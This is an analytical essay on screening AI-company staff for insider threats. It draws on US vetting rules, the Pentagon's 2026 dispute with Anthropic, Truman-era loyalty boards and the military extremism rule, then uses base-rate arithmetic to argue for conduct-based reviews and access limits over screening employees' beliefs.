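The US government already requires vetting of some private employees without giving them clearances. People who work with certain dangerous germs and toxins must pass an FBI security risk assessment, which checks for specific disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal record. Foreigners can pass, but the law excludes nationals of states that sponsor terrorism unless they are permanent US residents. Operators of nuclear power plants must check the background of anyone who will enter sensitive areas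 unescorted and arrange a psychological assessment for them. They must also train supervisors to notice worrying changes in behaviour.

Either system could be adapted for employees who can copy the weights of a company's best models. This group could be small, so the checks could be thorough, and an employee who was refused access could often move to other work. Extending the checks to everyone who knows a valuable insight would be much harder, because that may include most of the research staff. Neither system would do much to screen out an open-access idealist or a safety activist with no foreign ties and a clean record.

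### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon cited Anthropic's foreign staff as an argument against the company. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to deal with sabotage and spying by hostile suppliers.

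Two weeks later, Under Secretary Emil Michael raised concerns about Anthropic's workforce in a court declaration. JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks* quotes his claim that the company employed many foreign nationals, including many from China, and that this increased the risk if those employees complied with China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Michael accepted that other leading AI companies might carry similar risks, but thought their security and trustworthy behaviour reduced them. He considered Anthropic different because of its leaders' conduct.

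Foreign employees therefore seem to have been a supporting argument for the designation, not the main reason. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, as the government's entire rationale. In the memo's conclusion, which the order quotes, Michael complains about Anthropic's contract terms, its alleged demand for a role in approving operations, its statements to the press and its questions about how the military had used Claude, but not about anyone's nationality.

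The Pentagon had also vetted Anthropic before the dispute. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it received Top Secret facility and personnel clearances after an 18-month process. The clearances are good evidence that the Pentagon once trusted the company, but they don't show that anyone had vetted its foreign employees, who would not normally be eligible for clearances.

The courts disagreed about what the company's open defiance implied. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the military's terms. In August the California court found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a separate designation under another law. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared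 that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

As Michael says, Chinese law can be used to put pressure on people, and Guideline B is meant to address that kind of risk. But an adjudicator applying it would ask which employees have relatives or property within Beijing's reach, whether anyone has approached them and what they can access. In the quoted passage of his declaration, Michael treats the employees as a single group.

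## Screening for conduct rather than belief: from loyalty boards to an AI company's program

In March 1947 President Harry Truman ordered loyalty checks on every civilian employee and job applicant in the executive branch. The order affected more than two million employees, according to the encyclopedia entry *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*. The checks were meant to find disloyal insiders by asking what they believed and whom they knew. In 2021 the Pentagon tried a narrower approach with its rule on extremism in the armed forces, which bans a list of acts and mostly leaves private opinions alone. Both are useful precedents for an AI company that wants to screen its staff.

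### The loyalty boards

Truman's *Executive Order 9835* (Truman Library) allowed an agency to dismiss an employee if it had reasonable grounds to believe the person was disloyal. The order lists six kinds of evidence. Five mainly concern what someone had done or advocated, such as spying, sabotage, calling for violent revolution or leaking confidential documents. The sixth is membership in, affiliation with or "sympathetic association" with any group the Attorney General had designated as subversive, though the order doesn't define "sympathetic association".

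Investigators looked for such sympathies in the files of the FBI, the police and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, and checked with schools and former employers. Taking part in protests or strikes could prompt an investigation, according to the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*. One board asked an employee about writing to the Red Cross to oppose separating donated blood by race. The New England Historical Society quotes a 1947 FBI report that mentions possible "Communist or pro-Soviet sympathies" and suspicious acquaintances in the case of Isador Lubin, an economist in the administration. The FBI had investigated Lubin a few years earlier and found no misconduct.

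On paper, the accused had more rights than most private employees have today. They received written charges, could bring a lawyer to a hearing and could appeal. But the FBI could withhold informants' names, even from the agency deciding the case. Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff for the US Employment Service, lost her job on the word of informants whom neither she nor the board could identify. An appeals court upheld the dismissal, and in 1951 the Supreme Court split evenly, which left that ruling in place.

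In 1951, Truman's *Executive Order 10241* lowered the standard from reasonable grounds to a "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty. It is very hard for anyone to remove all doubt about their own sympathies. President Eisenhower replaced the programme with his own in 1953, according to vLex's *Loyalty-Security Programs*.

By then the government had checked about 4.8 million people and investigated roughly 26,000 of them in depth. It dismissed or refused to hire about 560 on loyalty grounds, and nearly 7,000 resigned or withdrew their applications before a decision. A common estimate for both presidents' programmes up to 1956 is 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations. Nobody knows how many of those who resigned had something to hide, because innocent people might also have resigned to avoid a humiliating and expensive hearing.

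Even the decisions against employees were often not findings of disloyalty. An internal State Department document counts 30 adverse decisions by the department's board. Three were on loyalty grounds, 15 were security decisions in which loyalty was an issue, and 12 concerned security alone. The document partly attributes the low number to a purge the department carried out before the programme began.

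The programme found very few people whose loyalty was in real doubt, according to *Truman orders loyalty checks of federal employees*. In 1950 Seth Richardson, who chaired its review board, told a Senate committee that about three million checks had uncovered no cases of espionage. This was partly because many of the Soviet Union's wartime sources had already left the government. But Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, kept her job through the programme's first two years while passing information to the Soviet Union. The FBI identified her from decrypted Soviet cables. Courts later overturned her convictions because of how the FBI had gathered evidence and arrested her.

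Real spies had good reason to avoid the behaviour that loyalty boards looked for. According to a 1950 article in a socialist newspaper, reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, few of the spies on trial had been politically active, since spymasters don't usually recruit people whose past would attract suspicion. The newspaper opposed the loyalty programme, but the point is sound. Its example of a victim was James Kutcher, a Veterans Administration clerk who had lost both legs in the Second World War. The agency dismissed him because he belonged to the Socialist Workers Party, and he didn't get his job back until 1956.

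Haynes and Klehr used the decrypted cables to identify about 350 people in the United States who had secret relationships with Soviet intelligence. Many were communists, so a defender of the programme could argue that communist belief was connected with spying. But the Communist Party had at least 50,000 members during the war, so even if all 350 had belonged to it, more than 99% of members would have had no such relationship.

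### The Pentagon's list of acts

The Pentagon rewrote its rule on extremism after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The earlier version banned active advocacy of extremist ideology and active participation in extremist organisations, but the Department of Defense Inspector General (2022) found that it did not define these terms clearly enough.

The new version of the Department of Defense's *Handling Protest, Extremist, and Criminal Gang Activities* (2009), dated 20 December 2021, defines six extremist activities:

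- using or advocating unlawful force or other illegal means to deprive people of their rights
- using or advocating unlawful violence for political, religious, discriminatory or ideological goals
- supporting terrorism
- supporting the overthrow of the government by force, or trying to change its form by unlawful means
- encouraging defence personnel to break laws or disobey orders so as to disrupt military activities, or doing so oneself
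- advocating widespread unlawful discrimination

It then lists fourteen forms of active participation in extremist activities, including violence, recruiting, fundraising, leading a group, distributing propaganda and passing on information that endangers an operation. Most count only if the person knows of the extremist activity or intends to support it. A soldier may watch a rally and own extremist literature. Lawful campaigns to change discrimination law don't count as advocating discrimination, and troops keep their right to take grievances to Congress or an inspector general.

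The rule doesn't ban membership by itself, so belonging to the Ku Klux Klan would not automatically disqualify someone from service (Yousef, 2021). A loyalty board could have used membership in a group on the Attorney General's list as evidence of disloyalty.

However, the line between conduct and opinion is not always clear. Military Times (2022) noted that the rule covers "liking" a post. A like is an act, but its only harm is the opinion it expresses. The Pentagon counts a like only if it implies endorsement, so a commander has to guess what the person meant. Commanders are also supposed to notice signs that fall short of active participation and respond early, mainly with counselling, so a soldier's opinions can attract attention before he has broken the rule.

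Some critics of the Pentagon's efforts wanted them to go further and ban membership, while Pete Hegseth, now defence secretary, had called anti-extremism policies a "purge" (Wentling, 2024, *Advocates fear dismantling of DOD's extremism prevention, DEI programs*). At his confirmation hearing, Hegseth said the focus on extremism had created a climate that felt political (*Pentagon Watchdog Halts Review of Military Efforts to Root Out Extremism*, 2025).

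Both camps argued over a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation. In *Prohibited Extremist Activities in the U.S. Department of Defense*, Levine, Adams and colleagues (2023) found fewer than 100 substantiated cases a year among service members, most of them probably minor. Of the 704 people facing public federal charges over the Capitol attack by January 2022, 82 had a military background; 73 of them were veterans and fewer than ten were still serving. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that serving personnel were overrepresented, and thought that dividing the troops politically might be a greater danger than the radicalisation of a few.

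Smith and Dearen (2024), in *Takeaways from AP's report on a study into extremism in the military*, objected that the study's arrest figures were nearly two years old when it came out. By then 209 people with military backgrounds had been arrested, making up 15.2% of the total rather than the study's 11.6%, and the share later reached 18%. They also cited a University of Maryland database in which active-duty personnel made up 3.2% of extremist cases from 2017 to 2022, though they were less than 1% of adults. In its *Clarification Regarding Report on 'Prohibited Extremist Activities'*, the Institute for Defense Analyses answered that it had used the best data available before its fieldwork ended in March 2022, and accepted that newer data might change the findings.

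The critics were right that the study's main numbers were out of date. But most of the additional arrests were of veterans, whom the rule generally doesn't cover. The 3.2% figure is more relevant, though it compares a mostly young and male workforce with all adults, and young men commit more violence than other people. Neither side had the data to show how serving troops compare with civilians of the same age and sex.

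The rule has survived under Hegseth. The Pentagon's inspector general dropped a review of counter-extremism training in February 2025, but the Department of War's *DoW Instructions*, an official list with entries up to August 2026, still includes the rule. Its third revision is dated 9 June 2025. The U.S. Army's version, *Army Directive 2025-21 (Handling Protest, Extremist, and Criminal Gang Activities)*, from October 2025, keeps nearly all the 2021 definitions but removes gender identity from its list of types of discrimination.

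Commanders still apply it too. In the year to September 2025, the services recorded 169 allegations, 55 of which concerned criminal gangs, and referred 103 for investigation, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Annual Report to Congress as Required by Section 554* (2026). By the end of the year, investigators had finished 47 of those cases and substantiated 37, 36 of which led to action. That is a high success rate, but the services had already set aside 68 other allegations without referring them, and the inspector general didn't verify the figures.

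### Five offenders among 5,000 staff

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, five of whom will steal or sabotage something. It buys a test that catches 80% of offenders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test will flag four of the five offenders, along with about 250 innocent people (5% of 4,995). The chance that a flagged employee is an offender is

4/(4 + 250) = 1.6%

A manager who treats the flag as proof would be wrong more than 98% of the time, even though the test isn't especially bad compared with other attempts to predict behaviour. Offenders are so rare that even a small error rate among innocent staff produces many more false positives than true ones.

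| Innocent staff wrongly flagged | Offenders caught | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | about 250 | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 4 | about 25 | 14% |
| 0.05% | 4 | 2 or 3 | about 60% |

A small team could check 25 false positives carefully and quietly, but with 250 it would have to rush and might easily miss the four offenders. Repeating the test every year would flag more innocent employees. If errors were independent from year to year, an innocent employee with a 5% chance of being flagged each year would have a 40% chance of being flagged at least once in ten years.

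The assumption of five offenders is also deliberately high. If there were only one, a test that wrongly flags 5% would produce about 300 false positives for each offender it caught.

Beliefs make particularly poor tests because many harmless people share them. Between 5% and 9% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2026 petition on slowing AI development, so treating a signature as a warning sign would flag 250 to 450 people in a company of 5,000. If employees resembled the American public, a question about whether some current AI is sentient would flag about 850. There is also no evidence that either test would catch any offenders.

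Levine and colleagues ran into the same problem when they searched 5,803 military court opinions for words that might indicate extremism or gang activity. The search flagged 78 opinions, but human readers found that only 17 involved either. Six of the other 61 were duplicates, six involved racial slurs without wider advocacy, and 49 used a search term in some other context, such as a reference to the September 11 attacks. The search wrongly flagged only about 1% of the irrelevant opinions, yet more than three-quarters of its results were wrong.

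An AI company that searched staff messages for suspicious words would probably do worse, because safety researchers routinely write about deception, sabotage and stolen weights for their work.

### A programme for an AI company

General guidance on insider risk also favours looking at behaviour. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2020) recommends that a team from several departments assess concerning behaviour, because no reliable profile of an offender exists. Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (2022) combines monitoring and access limits with measures that give staff reasons to stay loyal. Levine and colleagues suggest matching the response to the offence and trying counselling first when the behaviour isn't clearly criminal.

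For an AI company, these ideas could become six rules:

1. Access rules apply whatever the cause. Copying model weights to a personal account is the same breach whether the employee wants to help humanity, a rival or a foreign government.
2. A review starts from conduct. Examples are seeking access that the job doesn't require, copying unusual amounts of confidential material, using a colleague's credentials, tampering with logs, or hiding an outside job or a foreign contact that company policy requires staff to report.
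3. The security team doesn't record lawful speech, including petitions, blog posts, political donations and opinions about AI consciousness.
4. A second reviewer from outside the employee's chain of command must agree before the company imposes a lasting penalty.
5. The employee gets written reasons, sees the evidence and can appeal to someone who took no part in the decision.
6. Staff can raise concerns through a protected route that the security team doesn't control.

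Under this programme, Google could have investigated Linwei Ding's copying, hidden jobs and false badge scans without considering his nationality or his feelings about China.

The ban on recording speech needs one exception, for statements of a plan to break a rule. The company should act if an employee says "I'm going to upload our weights on Friday," but not if the employee says "developers should publish their weights," which is an opinion. A remark such as "somebody ought to leak this model" falls in between. A manager should talk to the person, who may just have been angry, but the remark probably shouldn't go in a permanent file.

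The second reviewer helps most if they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose the initial test flags four offenders and 25 innocent people, and the second reviewer wrongly upholds 10% of the innocent cases and clears 10% of the guilty ones. On average, 3.6 offenders and 2.5 innocent people would remain flagged. But if the file mentions that the employee was born in China or signed a petition, both reviewers may share a prejudice, and the second check would then achieve much less. The company should therefore leave such facts out of the file unless they are part of the alleged breach.

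Reviewers should delete the files of people they clear once a fixed period has passed. The loyalty programme instead kept a central index of everyone any agency had investigated since 1939. In a March 1950 letter, published by the Truman Library, Truman resisted disclosing loyalty files partly because disclosure would be unfair to innocent people.

Appeals can conflict with security if showing an employee the evidence would reveal how the company detects theft. In that case, the company could give the full evidence to an independent reviewer and a summary to the employee. It could also suspend the employee's access while it investigates and keep them on full pay, which protects the model without deciding that the person is guilty.

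The protected route should come with clear rules on working with outside organisations, which the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 asked for. A company could also publish yearly totals of reviews, penalties and successful appeals, so that staff can see whether the programme mostly catches breaches or bothers critics.

US law limits screening for belief only in some cases. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects religious belief, including some moral convictions held as strongly as a religion. The National Labor Relations Act protects most employees below management level when they act together over working conditions, which may cover some petitions. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, and New York protects many political activities outside working hours. A federal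 law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has also protected certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Where no such protection applies, a private company can often lawfully dismiss someone for a political opinion, so the programme's third rule goes further than the law in many states.

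### Three invented employees

Ines writes a popular blog arguing that companies should publish the weights of all their models. The blog gives the security team no reason to open a file on her. Later she asks for access to the weights of an unreleased model, and the system sends an alert because her listed project doesn't need them. Her manager tells the reviewer that Ines has just moved to a team that compresses models, so the company grants the access and closes the review.

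If Ines had no such explanation, the company should refuse the request and ask her about it. The request alone would not justify dismissing her, since curious engineers also ask for things they don't need. If logs showed that she had copied the weights to her own computer, the company should revoke her access immediately. Her views would then be relevant, because investigators would urgently need to know whether she had uploaded the file. Levine and colleagues propose a similar rule for the armed forces, under which an extremist motive could lead to a heavier sentence for a crime but would not be a separate crime.

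Rafael signs a petition asking the government to prepare for a slowdown in AI development. His manager sends the list of signatories to the security team, which deletes it and tells the manager not to send such a list again. Months later, Rafael believes that the company has misreported a safety test. He uses the protected reporting route, gets no useful answer and takes the evidence to a regulator. The company's lawyers may need to check whether the law covers everything he sent, but neither the petition nor his complaint is a reason to review him.

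Suppose Rafael had instead sent the test results to a friend at another AI company. That would be a breach even if he was right about the test. The response should depend on how sensitive the material was and whether he knew the rule, and a warning might be enough.

Peter was born in Ohio and has no relatives abroad. A foreign trade official he met at a conference pays him for advice and asks about unreleased models. Company policy requires him to report this, but he answers "no" to the annual form's question about contact with foreign officials. A colleague who received a similar offer reports it and mentions that Peter accepted one.

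Checking only foreign staff would have missed Peter. The company suspends his access to weights and asks him to explain. He might have thought the official was a private consultant, or the official might have threatened him. If he corrects the form promptly and there is nothing unusual in the logs, he might keep his job but with less sensitive work. If he lies again, the company has good grounds to dismiss him, and if he seems to have passed on secrets, it should call the FBI.

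Under the same rules, Rafael gets no review, Ines gets a short one and Peter gets a serious one. A programme based on belief might well have reviewed Rafael seriously and Peter not at all, since Peter never expressed an opinion.

### The believer who shows no sign

A serious objection to this approach is that a careful believer may do nothing suspicious until the day of the theft. Ana Montes memorised classified material at work and typed it up at home, so there was little copying to detect. She also passed a polygraph. When a colleague reported concerns about her in 1996, an investigator interviewed her and found nothing. She spied for another five years.

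Investigators may also have no recruiter to notice, since Herbig found that 60% of the American spies who began after 1990 had volunteered. Someone leaking model weights might need even less contact with other people. Whoever leaked LLaMA may have been an approved user who downloaded the files as Meta intended.

Screening for belief wouldn't solve this problem, because it would mostly identify people who are open about what they think. A careful believer can keep quiet about their views, as Montes did, and would have more reason to do so if the company were screening for them.

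A better answer is to limit what any one person can do, since those limits work whatever the motive. In the company of 5,000, one employee in 1,000 is a potential offender. If only 50 people can copy the weights, and they are no more or less trustworthy than the rest, the chance that the group includes at least one offender is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%

If copying also requires two people to agree, a theft needs two offenders in the group. The chance of that is only about 0.1%.

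The real benefit would be smaller, because friends may share a cause, an open-weights enthusiast may deliberately seek a job with access, and a tired colleague may approve a request without reading it. But the company would still be much safer than one that relied on spotting the insider in time, and it wouldn't have to ask anyone what they believe. Levine and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the Pentagon's civilian staff and contractors, who keep their full free-speech rights. They judged that the most effective legal tools for this group were decisions about access to information, systems and buildings.

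Access limits also slow down research, and executives may demand exceptions even though they too can be ideologically motivated. The limits protect algorithmic insights less well than weights, even if a company divides some projects so that few people know every part. To protect those insights, the company relies heavily on its employees' willingness to keep secrets, and investigating their opinions will probably make them less willing.
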